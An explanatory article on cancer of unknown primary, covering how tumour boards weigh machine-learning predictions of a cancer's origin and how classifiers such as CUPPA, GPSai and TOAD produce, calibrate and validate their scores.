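# How tumour boards weigh AI predictions of where a cancer began

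## What does a tumour board do when nobody can find where a cancer started?

Cancer of unknown primary (CUP) is cancer that has already spread when doctors find it and whose starting point, the primary site, they cannot locate with standard tests. A biopsy has confirmed the cancer, but doctors choose most cancer treatments according to the organ where the cancer began. A tumour board, a meeting of specialists who agree a diagnosis and a treatment plan, usually decides what to do. Some boards now also have an origin prediction, which is a machine-learning model's estimate of the cancer type that the tumour most resembles.

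Raghav (2025), an oncologist at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, describes a woman of 47 who sought help after three months of abdominal bloating. A CT scan showed tumours in her liver, her lymph nodes and the lining of her abdomen. A biopsy confirmed carcinoma, and the staining pattern resembled that of bowel cancer. Colonoscopy, upper endoscopy and mammography found no primary tumour. A molecular test for the tissue of origin was also inconclusive, but her doctors still had to choose a treatment soon.

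### How many patients, and how they fare

Estimates of CUP's share of all cancers range from under 1% to about 4%. Raghav gives 2 to 4%. Onkopedia's *CUP Syndrome* (2025), a German guideline, gives 1 to 3%, and about 1% in recent German registry data. The US National Cancer Institute's *Cancer of Unknown Primary (CUP) Treatment (PDQ®)* gives less than 1%, but that figure assumes genomic profiling and PET-CT scanning, which not every patient gets.

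Much of the disagreement comes from the definition. Doctors diagnose CUP when tests fail to show where a cancer started, so the count depends on which tests they use and how thoroughly they search. Better scans and stains mean that fewer patients fit the definition, so *“Metastatic Cancer of Unknown Primary” or “Primary Metastatic Cancer”?* warns against comparing studies from different decades. *Advancements in Diagnostics and Therapeutics for Cancer of Unknown Primary* reports that Swiss rates rose from 10.3 per 100,000 people in 1981 to 17.6 in 1997, then fell to 5.8 by 2014.

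Differences in how cases are recorded also make the figures less reliable. German clinics and pathology departments report about 3,760 cases a year with tissue proof from a metastasis. Another 1,500 or so are based only on clinical judgement or a death certificate, or the registry doesn't record how they were diagnosed. Including them makes the disease look 40% more common.

The outlook for patients with CUP is poor. Onkopedia gives a median survival of 6 to 10 months in published studies but only about 3 months in registries, where a fifth of patients are alive after a year. Survival is probably longer in studies because patients have to be fairly fit to enter one, so figures from CUP trials may be too optimistic for patients in general.

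### The favourable minority and everyone else

For some patients, treatment hardly depends on finding the primary tumour. A woman whose only detectable cancer is an adenocarcinoma (a cancer that forms glands) in the lymph nodes of one armpit almost certainly has breast cancer, even if no scan shows a lump in the breast. Doctors treat her for breast cancer that has spread to the nodes, and Onkopedia reports five-year survival of 50 to 88% in this group. They likewise treat squamous cancer in the neck nodes like a head and neck cancer, and serous carcinoma spread over a woman's abdominal lining like ovarian cancer. Finding the primary is also less important for patients with one or very few metastases, because surgery or radiotherapy can sometimes cure them.

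*Bridging the gap* (2026), a short review of targeted treatment for CUP, reports that these favourable groups make up 15 to 20% of cases. Their care is the oldest form of site-specific treatment, which means treatment chosen as if the cancer had started in the presumed site. Doctors can choose it by recognising a pattern, without a model.

The favourable group changes as tests improve. Raghav still lists men with bone metastases and a raised prostate-specific antigen as a favourable subset of CUP. But Onkopedia has removed them, on the ground that stains now identify prostate cancer reliably enough to diagnose it as such. Other patients have moved from the unfavourable group to the favourable one. The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) now counts tumours with a colon-type staining pattern as favourable, and the woman with the bloated abdomen has such a tumour. Raghav would give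 her a three-drug regimen for metastatic bowel cancer.

The remaining 80 to 85% have no such pattern. Their standard first treatment is empirical chemotherapy, a broad regimen that doctors use when they do not know where the cancer started. It usually pairs a platinum drug with a taxane or with gemcitabine. The evidence for choosing one partner over the other is thin. Raghav cites a pooled analysis of 32 studies and 42 regimens that found none clearly better than the rest. An origin prediction could change the most for these patients, since it might move them from empirical chemotherapy to site-specific treatment.

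### The standard work-up, and why each step can fail

Most people whose cancer is first found as metastases are not ultimately diagnosed with CUP. *Carcinoma of unknown primary (CUP)* (Beauchamp, Moran and colleagues, 2023) estimates that doctors find the primary in about two thirds of them, during the investigation or later. The work-up starts with cheap, general tests and moves to more specific ones.

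The doctor asks about earlier cancers, smoking, symptoms and family history, and examines places where a small primary tumour can be missed, such as the breasts, testicles and skin. Blood tests look for tumour markers. A small tumour may cause no symptoms, and an old one may be easy to forget. Breast and kidney cancers can return very late, and a doctor who misses the connection will label the recurrence as cancer of unknown primary (CUP). Onkopedia suggests sequencing the old and new tumours and comparing them. Markers can also suggest different organs. The woman in Raghav's case had raised CA-125, which doctors associate with ovarian cancer, but also had stains typical of the bowel.

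Every patient should have a CT scan of the chest, abdomen and pelvis. Some also have PET-CT, which shows tissue that takes up unusual amounts of a radioactive sugar. How often PET finds the primary tumour depends heavily on which patients are scanned. In a pooled analysis of 38 studies and 2,795 patients, cited by the National Cancer Institute, it found a primary in 22%. A different analysis, in Onkopedia, gives 54%, ranging from 74% for patients with brain metastases to 37–38% for those with disease in the lymph nodes or abdominal lining.

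Another possible explanation, which Raghav sets out as a hypothesis, is that the cancer spreads very early and the immune system then destroys the primary tumour or keeps it too small for a scan to detect. In some patients, even a post-mortem examination does not find the primary tumour.

The pattern of spread is an unreliable clue to where a cancer started. Pancreatic cancers that present as cancer of unknown primary (CUP) spread to bone more often than pancreatic cancer usually does, while lung cancers that present as CUP do so less often than usual. Doctors use endoscopy to examine the bowel, lungs or bladder only when findings point there. Onkopedia advises against searching symptom-free regions beyond the basic programme of tests, and against repeating the search later, because neither helps to find the primary.

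Pathologists prefer a core-needle biopsy, which preserves the tissue's structure, to a fine-needle sample of loose cells. Biopsies have been getting smaller, even though more tests now need tissue. A sample may be mostly dead tissue, or contain so few cancer cells that DNA from normal cells hides their mutations. A single biopsy may also miss some of the variation within a tumour.

**Appearance under the microscope.** The pathologist first looks at a slide with the routine stain, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), to separate carcinomas from lymphomas, melanomas and sarcomas, and then divides the carcinomas into subtypes. Beauchamp and colleagues report that around 60% of CUPs are adenocarcinomas, which form glands, and the shape of the glands can hint at an organ. Tall, crowded cells with patches of dead tissue suggest the bowel, while a single low layer of cells suggests the pancreas or bile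 ducts. The 30% of tumours that are poorly differentiated or undifferentiated are harder to place because their cells have lost most of the features that would tie them to an organ. Glands can also mislead, since mesotheliomas and some germ cell tumours form them too.

**Immunohistochemistry** is the pathologist's main test for origin. Antibodies bind to particular proteins in the tumour cells and leave a visible stain. Pathologists first sort tumours mostly by two keratin proteins, CK7 and CK20, then use other markers to narrow the possible origins. A tumour that lacks CK7 but has CK20 and CDX2 probably came from the large bowel, while TTF-1 suggests the lung.

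All of these rules have exceptions. In the figures that Beauchamp and colleagues collect, only 66% of colorectal cancers show the textbook keratin pattern. TTF-1 appears in only about 80% of lung adenocarcinomas, and also in 2% of breast cancers. GATA3, a standard breast marker, appears in 16% of pancreatic adenocarcinomas. The hardest pattern to interpret is probably CK7 without CK20 and with little or no CDX2, which suggests the pancreas, bile ducts or upper gut but does not exclude the lung.

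The test is also weakest for the tumours that most need it, because the more poorly differentiated a tumour is, the fewer of these proteins it makes. Beauchamp and colleagues insist that nobody should base a final diagnosis on immunohistochemistry alone.

Every extra stain uses up tissue. Pathologists use an average of 8.8 stains to evaluate a metastatic tumour, according to Raghav, and nearly two thirds of patients with CUP will at some point have too little tissue left for molecular profiling. A pathologist who keeps staining to find the primary site may use up the tissue needed for an origin classifier or a search for drug targets. Beauchamp and colleagues now run a short panel of stains first and take the case to a multidisciplinary meeting before cutting more tissue.

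### Why a name for the site matters

The primary site matters partly because it affects the choice of drugs. Bowel, lung and breast cancer have different standard regimens, and a platinum-based compromise may work less well than the standard regimen for any of them. The site can also affect the choice of drugs aimed at a mutation. For example, the BRAF V600E mutation occurs in several cancers, but doctors combine a BRAF inhibitor with a drug against the protein MEK in melanoma and with one against EGFR in bowel cancer. Raghav lists the choice of pairing for patients with CUP as an open question.

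Money is another reason. Regulators approve many drugs for specific cancers, and insurers tend to base coverage on those approvals. In Germany, Onkopedia advises doctors to apply for coverage in advance if they want to give immunotherapy "as for" lung cancer to a patient with CUP confined to the lymph nodes of the chest. A firmer diagnosis makes such an application easier to justify.

Trials also recruit by diagnosis. A patient without a named site will not normally qualify for a lung cancer trial, while trials for CUP require that no site has been named. Naming a site can therefore make a patient eligible for some trials and ineligible for others. CUPISCO, a randomised trial published in 2024, found that targeted drugs modestly delayed progression in CUP. It took patients only after experts had centrally reviewed the pathology and each case. *Cancer of unknown primary*, the ESMO guideline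 (Krämer, Bochtler and Pauli, 2023), provides algorithms for separating CUP from other cancers, and a German-language press release from idw gives better access to trials as one purpose of the standard definition.

Naming the primary site may not help every patient. US regulators have approved several drugs for any solid tumour with the right molecular feature, such as an NTRK or RET fusion, and the site matters less for those drugs. Where treatment does depend on the site, a correct answer helps only as far as a CUP that resembles a bowel cancer, for example, also responds like one. Onkopedia leaves open whether CUP is a collection of ordinary cancers with hidden primaries or a disease in its own right, and trials of treatment by predicted site have given mixed results.

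### Who sits on the boards, and who answers for the decision

A tumour board for CUP normally includes a medical oncologist, a pathologist and a radiologist. Surgeons, radiation oncologists and interventional radiologists (who take biopsies under image guidance) join when needed. The board decides whether the work-up is complete or another test is worth the delay, whether the patient fits a favourable group, and what treatment to recommend. Some of these decisions are difficult. For example, a large mass in the liver may be a metastasis from somewhere else or a primary cancer of the bile ducts inside the liver, and scans and stains often can't distinguish the two.

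A molecular tumour board has the narrower job of interpreting genomic sequencing results, so geneticists, molecular pathologists and often bioinformaticians sit beside the oncologists. They ask which of the tumour's alterations matter and whether a drug exists for any of them. According to Onkopedia, sequencing finds alterations in more than 85% of cancers of unknown primary, but molecular tumour boards can make a well-founded treatment recommendation for only about a third of patients. In Germany, doctors attach that recommendation to the application for cost coverage.

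Both boards only advise. The pathologist signs the pathology report and is responsible for what it states about the tissue. The treating oncologist is responsible for the treatment, which also needs the patient's consent. Formal rules vary between countries, but this division is usual. The pathologist can report that the tissue favours a bowel cancer, but whether to treat the patient for bowel cancer also depends on the scans, the endoscopy and the history. The oncologist therefore has to adopt a working diagnosis that no single specialist has proved.

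### Where an origin prediction comes in

Raghav divides the work-up into three tiers. The first includes the history, blood tests, scans and pathology with immunohistochemistry. The second includes special investigations suggested by the first tier's results, and the third includes molecular profiling and discussion by the multidisciplinary team. An origin prediction belongs in the third tier, after the ordinary methods have failed to identify the origin. It often uses the same scarce tissue as the search for drug targets. Classifiers that read routine H&E slides are an exception, and could in principle run much earlier.

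Doctors do not have to order origin profiling. Raghav describes it as an adjunct, preferably for research settings, and reports that clinical guidelines advise against its routine use in CUP. According to Onkopedia, AI predictions agree with the clinical and microscopic picture in around 60 to 80% of cases, a rate it considers far too low for routine practice. That rate measures agreement with other evidence because the true origin is seldom known. Onkopedia estimates that doctors reliably identify the primary during the course of the disease in fewer than 10% of patients, so a board will rarely learn whether the prediction it accepted or rejected was right.

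## How does a model predict a tumour's origin, and what does its score mean?

An origin classifier is a model that assigns a tumour to one type on a fixed list of cancers. Developers train it on tumours of known origin, then apply it to tumours of unknown origin. This can only work if a metastasis keeps some trace of the tissue where the cancer began. Bochtler and Krämer (2019), in *Does Cancer of Unknown Primary (CUP) Truly Exist*, treat this as an assumption for CUP. It holds well for metastases of known origin, since the better classifiers place more than nine in ten of them correctly.

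### What a tumour keeps from its tissue

A lung cell and a bowel cell carry the same genes but use different ones. Cancer cells keep part of the pattern of gene activity of the tissue they came from. A laboratory can measure this pattern by sequencing RNA, the working copies a cell makes of the genes it is using. Immunohistochemistry also relies on this pattern, but a stain for TTF-1 or CDX2 shows one protein at a time, while RNA sequencing covers thousands of genes at once.

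Cells also attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to their DNA. The tags sit mostly at CpG sites and help keep unneeded genes switched off. Each tissue has its own methylation pattern, which cells copy when they divide, so a metastasis inherits much of it.

Mutations offer several kinds of clue. Some occur mainly in one kind of cancer, such as APC mutations in bowel cancer and the fusion of TMPRSS2 with ERG in prostate cancer (Darmofal, Suman and colleagues, 2023, *Deep Learning Model for Tumor Type Prediction*). Clues this specific are scarce in CUP, where the most commonly mutated gene is TP53, which mutates in almost every kind of cancer. The type of damage can be more useful. Tobacco smoke and ultraviolet light each leave characteristic changes in the DNA, so a tumour full of ultraviolet damage probably began in the skin.

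The position of mutations also matters, because it depends on how a cell packs its DNA, which differs between tissues. Even a mutation that does nothing for the cancer therefore provides some evidence, though weak, of where the cancer started.

Finally, there is the shape and arrangement of the cells, which pathologists have always used and which image models now use as well.

### How CUPPA turns mutations into a score

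CUPPA (Cancer of Unknown Primary Prediction Algorithm) predicts a tumour's origin from its whole genome. Hartwig Medical Foundation's software documentation, *CUPPA*, describes a chain of logistic regressions. Each regression multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results for each cancer type and converts the totals into scores that sum to 1. CUPPA covers 40 cancer types.

One regression uses the positions of mutations. CUPPA divides the genome into 6,101 regions of 500,000 DNA letters and counts the single-letter mutations in each. For every cancer type, it has a reference profile made by adding up the counts from known tumours of that type. It compares the patient's profile with each reference using cosine similarity, which measures how closely the shapes of two profiles match, regardless of their overall size. With so many regions, the similarities are all close to 1, so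 CUPPA spreads them out before the regression uses them. In the documentation's example, similarities of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.87 become 0.95, 0.79 and 0.57.

Another regression uses the types of mutation. There are six kinds of single-letter change, and each can occur between 16 combinations of neighbouring letters, which makes 96 types. The effects of smoking and sunlight are visible in the mix of types.

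The remaining DNA regression uses what the documentation calls events. These include mutations in known cancer genes, gene fusions, inserted viruses such as HPV, duplication of the whole genome, the total number of mutations, and the patient's sex.

A further regression weights and combines the scores from these three into one DNA score per cancer type. *Comprehensive genomic profiling can improve diagnostic accuracy and Mullerian cancer treatment planning* (Garcia Dutton, Aryasomayajula and colleagues, 2026) reports the output for a woman of 57 with cancer spread across the lining of her abdomen. Her doctors had first treated her for presumed ovarian cancer. After surgery, the pathology favoured the endometrium, the lining of the womb, as the origin, while the clinical team favoured the lining of the abdomen. CUPPA's position regression gave endometrial cancer 0.77, its mutation-type regression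 0.83 and its event regression 0.70, and the combined score was 0.996.

The combined score is higher than all three scores that went into it because three fairly reliable clues favour the same one of 40 types. It's less likely that all three are wrong in the same way than that any one of them is wrong. The clues overlap, because they all come from the mutations of one tumour, but the combining regression learns its weights from real tumours, so it can allow for some of the overlap. Ovarian cancer came second in nearly all of the regressions. Garcia Dutton and colleagues consider the diagnosis resolved. The prediction matched the pathologist's opinion, but nobody had separate proof of where the cancer began.

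CUPPA then applies two rules that its developers wrote by hand. If the tumour has one of 64 gene fusions that are nearly diagnostic of a particular cancer, the software divides the scores of all other cancers by 100. It also sets the score for prostate cancer to zero in women and the score for ovarian cancer to zero in men, but leaves breast cancer possible in both.

When RNA data is available, CUPPA runs two more regressions, one on gene activity and one on unusual joins in the RNA, and combines their results into an RNA score. It multiplies the DNA and RNA scores for each cancer type and rescales the results to sum to 1. Because a near-zero DNA or RNA score could rule out a cancer type by itself, the software raises any score below 0.01 to 0.01 before multiplying.

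The reference profiles are much better supported for some cancers than for others. The documented training set includes 908 tumours in the largest breast cancer group, 85 endometrial cancers and nine cartilage tumours. The developers add 500 background mutations to every tumour's counts before building the profiles. This affects small groups most, pulling their reference profiles towards the average and giving position less influence.

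### How GPSai names an organ but not a subtype

GPSai is a commercial classifier from Caris Life Sciences, a US company that runs it on every tumour it profiles. Ghani, Helmstetter and colleagues (2025), who all work for the company, describe its design and validation in *GPSai*. The classifier's main input is the activity of about 10,000 genes. It also uses the patient's sex and, for each of 227 genes, whether the tumour has a harmful mutation in that gene. Unlike CUPPA, it doesn't use the positions of mutations across the genome.

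The developers trained 20 neural networks on 201,612 tumours. One network sorts tumours into 26 major categories, such as non-small cell lung cancer. The other 19 each cover one branch below those categories, and together they cover 64 subcategories. A tumour's data goes through all 20 networks, including those for branches where the tumour almost certainly doesn't belong.

Each network's scores sum to 1 within its own branch, so the subtype scores would be misleading on their own. A network that only distinguishes between types of lung cancer would assign a bowel tumour to one of those types. GPSai corrects for this by multiplying each subtype's score by the score of its parent category.

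Suppose that the first network gives non-small cell lung cancer 0.90, and the lung network gives adenocarcinoma 0.60. Then:

- score for non-small cell lung cancer = 0.90
- score for lung adenocarcinoma = 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54
- score left for all the other lung subtypes = 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36

GPSai reports a result only if its score is at least 0.55. In this example it would report non-small cell lung cancer but not adenocarcinoma, which scores 0.01 too low. The chance of lung adenocarcinoma is the chance of lung cancer times the chance of adenocarcinoma if the tumour is lung cancer, so a subtype can never score higher than its parent category. Because the scores for the major categories sum to 1, no more than one of them can reach 0.55.

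### Accuracy, and the cases left out of it

Ghani and colleagues tested GPSai on 21,106 tumours of known type that they had kept out of training. The classifier's top major category matched the submitted diagnosis in 95.0% of the tumours for which it made a prediction, and one of its top two matched in 98.3%. For metastases alone, the top category matched in 93.2%.

These percentages leave out tumours with no score of 0.55 or more, because GPSai makes no prediction for them. The call rate, the share of cases that get a prediction, was 96.3% in cancers of known origin. Counting cases without a prediction as failures, GPSai named the right major category in about 91.5% of these cancers. The call rate in CUP was 84.0% (372 of 443 cases), and in routine use in 2024 it was 82.1% of 3,850 CUP cases.

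The 95.0% is also an average over major categories, some of which are broad. The pancreas and bile ducts share one, so a bile duct tumour counts as correctly classified even if GPSai scores the pancreas higher. At the finer level, the positive predictive value (the share of predictions of a given type that matched the submitted diagnosis) was 92% for pancreatic adenocarcinoma, but only 40% for cholangiocarcinoma, the cancer of the bile ducts, and 20% for squamous carcinoma of the oesophagus. Ghani and colleagues suggest that some of the poorly predicted types are too rare to train the classifier well and that others are hard to tell apart by any method.

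This matters in CUP because bile duct cancer is also among the hardest to identify from stains, so the classifier may be least useful in some of the cases where the board most wants help.

Developers can raise accuracy by setting a higher cut-off for the score, but the model then names an origin for fewer tumours. Two classifiers from 2023 show how large this loss can be. Both use panels of cancer genes, which many hospitals already sequence to look for drug targets. *Utilizing Electronic Health Records (EHR) and Tumor Panel Sequencing to Demystify Prognosis* (Moon, LoPiccolo and colleagues, 2023) describes OncoNPC, which adds together the outputs of many small decision trees to choose among 22 cancer types. Darmofal and colleagues, at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, built GDD-ENS, which averages the outputs of ten neural networks to choose among 38.

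| Classifier | Cut-off | Known cancers that still get a call | Quality of those calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| OncoNPC | none | 100% | F1 of 0.784 |
| OncoNPC | 0.5 | 91.6% | F1 of 0.830 |
| OncoNPC | 0.9 | 65.2% | F1 of 0.942 |
| GDD-ENS | none | 100% | 78.8% correct |
| GDD-ENS | 0.75 | 71.9% | 92.7% correct |

(F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases that the model finds. It is 1 for a perfect model.)

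The GDD-ENS figures imply that predictions below its cut-off were right about 43% of the time. That is far better than guessing among 38 types, but not reliable enough to base a treatment on. A cut-off of 0.75 avoids most of the errors but also discards more than 800 correct predictions in a test set of 6,971. Any cut-off involves a trade-off between avoiding errors and keeping correct predictions. Caris chose 0.55 by plotting call rate against accuracy in metastatic tumours and looking for a balance.

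An accuracy figure therefore means little without the call rate and the number of cancer types the model can choose from. A developer can raise accuracy by having the model decline hard cases or by grouping similar cancers together, but neither makes the model better at telling bile duct cancer from pancreatic cancer.

### Models that use slides, fluid or methylation

Image models predict a tumour's origin without sequencing. *Deep Learning-based Computational Pathology Predicts Origins for Cancers of Unknown Primary* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced TOAD, which works from the routine H&E slide. The software cuts the slide image into thousands of small squares, and an image network turns each square into a list of numbers. Another network weights each square by how informative it is. TOAD then takes the weighted average of these lists, adds the patient's sex and scores 18 possible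 origins.

TOAD was right on 83.6% of 4,932 test slides, but most of those slides came from primary tumours. Its accuracy was 62.6% on the 882 metastases, and 56.0% on the 200 metastases that had needed five or more stains to diagnose.

Some patients are too ill for a biopsy but have fluid around the lungs or in the abdomen, and doctors can collect loose cancer cells from it with a needle. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction of tumor origin in cancers of unknown primary origin*, trained a model called TORCH on images of such cells. Its top answer was right in 82.6% of test cases, and one of its top three was right in 98.9%. But TORCH chooses among only five categories, one of which is benign disease, so getting the answer within three guesses is not very hard. Its "digestive" category covers the bowel, stomach, pancreas and liver, whose cancers need different drugs.

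Predicting origin from methylation is an older approach that is still developing. HealthDay (2026) reported on a model that Marco De Velasco of Kindai University in Japan presented at a cancer research meeting in April 2026. It uses 1,000 CpG regions to choose among 21 cancer types, and its developers trained and tested it on data from 7,476 patients. It was right in 94.7% of the test group. In an independent validation set of 31 cases from 17 cancer types, it was right in 27 (87.1%). With so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 95%, and most of the 17 types must have had only one or two cases each. It's too early to say whether the model is less accurate outside the data used to develop it.

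### When does a score of 0.8 mean 80%?

A model's scores can be positive and add up to 1 without being accurate probabilities. In 2021, *MicroRNA expression profiling with a droplet digital PCR assay enables molecular diagnosis* applied two algorithms to the same measurements from 53 CUP tumours. The first gave its top site a score above 60% in 43 tumours, and the second did so in only 25. The first gave scores above 90% in about 24 tumours, and the second in seven. These differences came entirely from the algorithms.

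A score can be read as a probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often its predictions are right. For example, about 80% of predictions scored 0.8 should be right.

CUPPA calibrates its raw scores in a separate step. For each cancer type, the developers sort tumours of known type by raw score, slide a window along the list and calculate what share of the tumours in each window are that type. They then convert raw scores into calibrated ones using isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. The Hartwig Medical Foundation reports that logistic regressions tend to be underconfident, so a raw score of 0.75 might correspond to a probability of 0.85. Calibration therefore lifts more predictions above 0.8, which the foundation treats as the threshold for a diagnosis.

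Darmofal and colleagues instead averaged the scores of ten neural networks, because single networks often give badly calibrated scores and averaging tends to help. In their test set, the averaged scores agreed well with the actual results, and better than the single networks' scores did. Ghani and colleagues describe no calibration step for GPSai. They show that predictions above its cut-off are usually right, but this doesn't establish that nine in ten predictions scored 0.9 are correct.

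A model's accuracy across all predictions above a cut-off can differ from its accuracy at the cut-off. *Impact of whole genome sequencing on the care pathway*, a Dutch study from 2025, cites a precision of 95% for CUPPA predictions above 0.8. That is an average over scores from 0.80 to 1.00, many of which are close to 1. If the calibration is good, a prediction with a score of 0.81 has an 81% chance of being correct, rather than 95%, so roughly one in five patients with that score would get the wrong diagnosis.

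Very high scores also need caution because they imply error rates too low to confirm with so few patients. Taken literally, the 0.996 for the woman with suspected endometrial cancer means that about four such predictions in 1,000 are wrong. Nobody could confirm that rate with the 85 endometrial tumours used for training, or with the 254 patients in the independent group that the Dutch study mentions. The score is good evidence that the tumour looks much more like endometrial cancer than like anything else on the list, but its third decimal place gives a board no useful information.

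Calibration also holds only for patients like those in whom it was measured. Suppose that two cancers are equally common in the training data, and that a tumour scores 0.80 for the first and 0.20 for the second. The tumour's features then favour the first by four to one. If the second cancer is three times as common as the first among patients with CUP, the odds shrink to four to three, and the probability of the first falls to 57%, although the model still scores it 0.80. Doctors can adjust a score for an individual patient in much the same way. All the calibration described here comes from tumours of known origin, and nobody knows the true mix of cancers in CUP.

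### Why nobody can state the accuracy in CUP

Measuring a model's accuracy requires comparing its predictions with the tumours' true origins, which are seldom found in CUP. Bochtler and Krämer report that the primary emerges during life in around 20% of patients in the literature, and in fewer in their own experience. Post-mortem examinations found it in 50 to 80%, but most of those series date from decades when the diagnostic work-up was much weaker.

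When the true primary is unknown, it is easy to mistake a test's call rate, the share of cases that receive an answer, for its accuracy. *Current status of development of methylation biomarkers* (2020) states that EPICUP, an earlier methylation test, could "correctly predict" the primary in 87% of CUP. Bochtler and Krämer report that the test named a putative origin in 188 of 216 patients, which is the same 87% and doesn't measure how many of those predictions were correct. GPSai's 84.0% is also a call rate for CUP cases.

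There are good reasons to expect a model to be less accurate in CUP than in known cancers. CUP tumours spread early and in unusual patterns, and their chromosomes are more disordered than those of ordinary metastases. Bochtler and Krämer describe work by Vikesa and coworkers, who compared the genetic profiles of CUP tumours with those of known cancer types. The CUP tumours were less similar to every type than ordinary metastases were. This was equally true of patients whose primary was later found, so the difference can't be explained only by the unsolved cases being unusual types of cancer.

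Scores are also lower for CUP than for known cancers. When Moon and colleagues applied OncoNPC to patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, the average top score was 0.881 for known cancers and 0.764 for CUP. Only 518 of the 971 CUP tumours scored above 0.8. *Comprehensive analysis of cancer of unknown primary* (2023) reports that a Chinese test based on gene activity gave no reliable prediction for nearly 30% of CUP cases, a higher share than among known cancers. The lower scores for more unusual tumours are reassuring, but they may still overstate the chance that a prediction is right.

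A classifier's scores have to add up to 1 across the cancers on its list, even if the patient's cancer isn't on it. Darmofal and colleagues tested GDD-ENS on 1,321 tumours of rare types that weren't on its list. It gave 471 of them (36%) a confident label, and every one of those labels was necessarily wrong. More than half of the small bowel and appendix cancers were classified as colorectal cancer, which is close enough that it might still lead to a sensible treatment. But of the 266 confident predictions that the researchers could assign to a distinct organ system, only 61% were in the right one.

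Moon and colleagues ran a similar check and found that OncoNPC's average score for cancers outside its list was 0.674. They conclude that the model resists overconfident errors. That seems generous, because 0.674, although lower than the average for known cancers, is still well above 0.5, one of the cut-offs at which they report results. A cut-off excludes many of the tumours that don't belong on the list, but a substantial minority still score above it.

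Even for cancers of known origin, the reference label is usually a pathologist's diagnosis, which may be wrong. GPSai's developers trained and tested it on the diagnoses that submitting hospitals entered. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison of pancreatic and bile duct cancers harder to interpret, since pathologists themselves often can't tell the two apart. Some of the predictions behind that 40% may therefore have been correct.

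Darmofal and colleagues found at least one clear case of a wrong label. GDD-ENS gave a tumour diagnosed as ovarian cancer a score of 0.998 for endometrial cancer. Pathologists changed the diagnosis to endometrial cancer after examining a later sample from the same patient. Wrong labels can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If pathologists regularly mistake one cancer for another, a model trained on their diagnoses will learn to make the same mistake, which will count as a correct prediction in testing.

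### What researchers measure instead

Researchers can't check predictions for CUP cases against the truth, so they check them against the best opinion available. Lu and colleagues collected 717 CUP cases and found 290 in which doctors had at some point settled on a likely primary. TOAD's top answer agreed with the doctors in 50% of these. Agreement rose to 75.5% for the 53 predictions with a score of at least 0.9. In cancers of known origin, predictions scored 0.95 or higher were right 98.5% of the time.

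The bands are not quite the same, but the gap is large enough to matter. Either TOAD was overconfident about CUP or the doctors were often wrong, and the data cannot show which. Agreement was 57% where the evidence for the doctors' answer was strong and 37% where it was weak, so the quality of their answer may matter. But the cases with weak evidence were probably harder for the model as well.

Other comparisons look better but have their own problems. In the Chinese series, the gene-activity test and immunohistochemistry agreed on the site in 143 of 162 cases, or 88%. But both methods depend on which genes the tumour is using, so misleading gene activity could make both wrong at once. *Integrative cfDNA profiling from low-pass whole-genome sequencing enables tissue-of-origin prediction in cancer* (2026) tested a classifier that uses fragments of tumour DNA in the blood. In 11 of 15 patients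 with CUP, its prediction matched the site that doctors had inferred. The sample was very small, and doctors could place all 15 cancers from stains and clinical findings, so these cases were easier than average.

Tian and colleagues tested TORCH on cases from one hospital, setting aside 587 whose origin was uncertain. TORCH was right in 79.3% of the rest. They then recalculated its accuracy with the 587 included, assuming first that every prediction for them was wrong and then that every one was right, which gave a range of 70.2% to 81.7%. Others could copy this method to show how much uncertain cases might change a result. It would be little use for CUP alone, though, because when the origin is uncertain in nearly every case, the range runs from close to 0% to close to 100%.

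Moon and colleagues found more convincing evidence, which did not depend on anyone's diagnosis. They calculated each CUP patient's inherited risk of eight common cancers from the DNA the patient was born with. OncoNPC uses the mutations that the tumour acquired later, so the inherited risk was new information. On average, patients had a higher inherited risk of the cancer OncoNPC had predicted for them than of the others, and the difference was larger among predictions with scores of 0.9 or more. The difference disappeared when the researchers shuffled the predictions at random.

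So the predictions carry information about where these cancers began. The link was weaker than in cancers of known origin, as one would expect if some predictions were wrong or if CUP is biologically more varied. This result applies only to groups, because inherited risk differs too little between people to confirm a prediction for one patient.

Comparing a model's overall mix of predictions with post-mortem findings gives another rough check. Post-mortem series found mostly lung, bowel and pancreatic primaries. Bochtler and Krämer noted that the gene-activity tests of the 2000s predicted more breast, bladder and bowel cancers than the post-mortems found, and fewer lung and pancreatic cancers. The post-mortems were older than the tests, so the mix of cancers may have changed. OncoNPC's most common predictions in CUP were lung, pancreas and breast, which fits the post-mortem findings better.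 But a model could get the proportions right and still assign the wrong cancers to individual patients.

Patients whose primary is found later should provide the best test. The EPICUP study used such cases but combined them with evidence from stains and microscopy, so its check was only partly independent. A clean study would record every prediction in advance, follow all the patients, and compare the predictions with each primary found by scans or a post-mortem. It would need many patients to yield a modest number of comparisons, since most would die without their primary being found.

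## What is the team shown, and who decides what reaches it?

Before a tumour board discusses an origin prediction, somebody has usually decided whether to report it, how much of the model's output to include and whether to flag it as important. At Caris, which developed GPSai, a pathologist makes many of these decisions. In Australia and France, results have gone from the laboratory to a panel of experts before reaching the treating doctor. England now has a national genomic test for CUP, but in the trial of this kind of testing, experts worked out the likely origin by reading the mutations themselves.

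### One answer or a ranked list

GPSai gives the doctor something close to a single answer, since only one major category can reach its reporting cut-off of 0.55. This is easy to read, but the cut-off alone doesn't show how close the runner-up came. A tumour that scores 0.56 for the pancreas and bile ducts might score 0.40 for the stomach, in which case a pathologist would look for a stain that distinguishes the two. If the remaining 0.44 were instead scattered over a dozen unlikely categories, there would be no obvious alternative to test for. The procedure that Ghani and colleagues describe also covers cases with more than one result, so some doctors may see alternatives too.

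*Machine learning-based tissue of origin classification for cancer of unknown primary diagnostics* (Nguyen, Van Hoeck and Cuppen, 2022) describes CUPLR (Cancer of Unknown Primary Location Resolver), a classifier that uses mutations from the whole genome to choose among 35 cancer types. Its report has three panels. The left panel gives the score for each cancer type. The middle panel lists the features that most raised or lowered the leading type's score. The right panel compares the patient's value for each feature with the average in people who have that cancer and the average in everyone else.

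In one example, CUPLR gives a tumour a score of 0.96 for non-small cell lung cancer, and the middle panel lists a fusion of the genes EML4 and ALK among the main reasons. The right panel shows that about 4% of patients with this lung cancer have the fusion, compared with about 0.1% of other patients. A pathologist can check this roughly 40-fold difference against what is already known.

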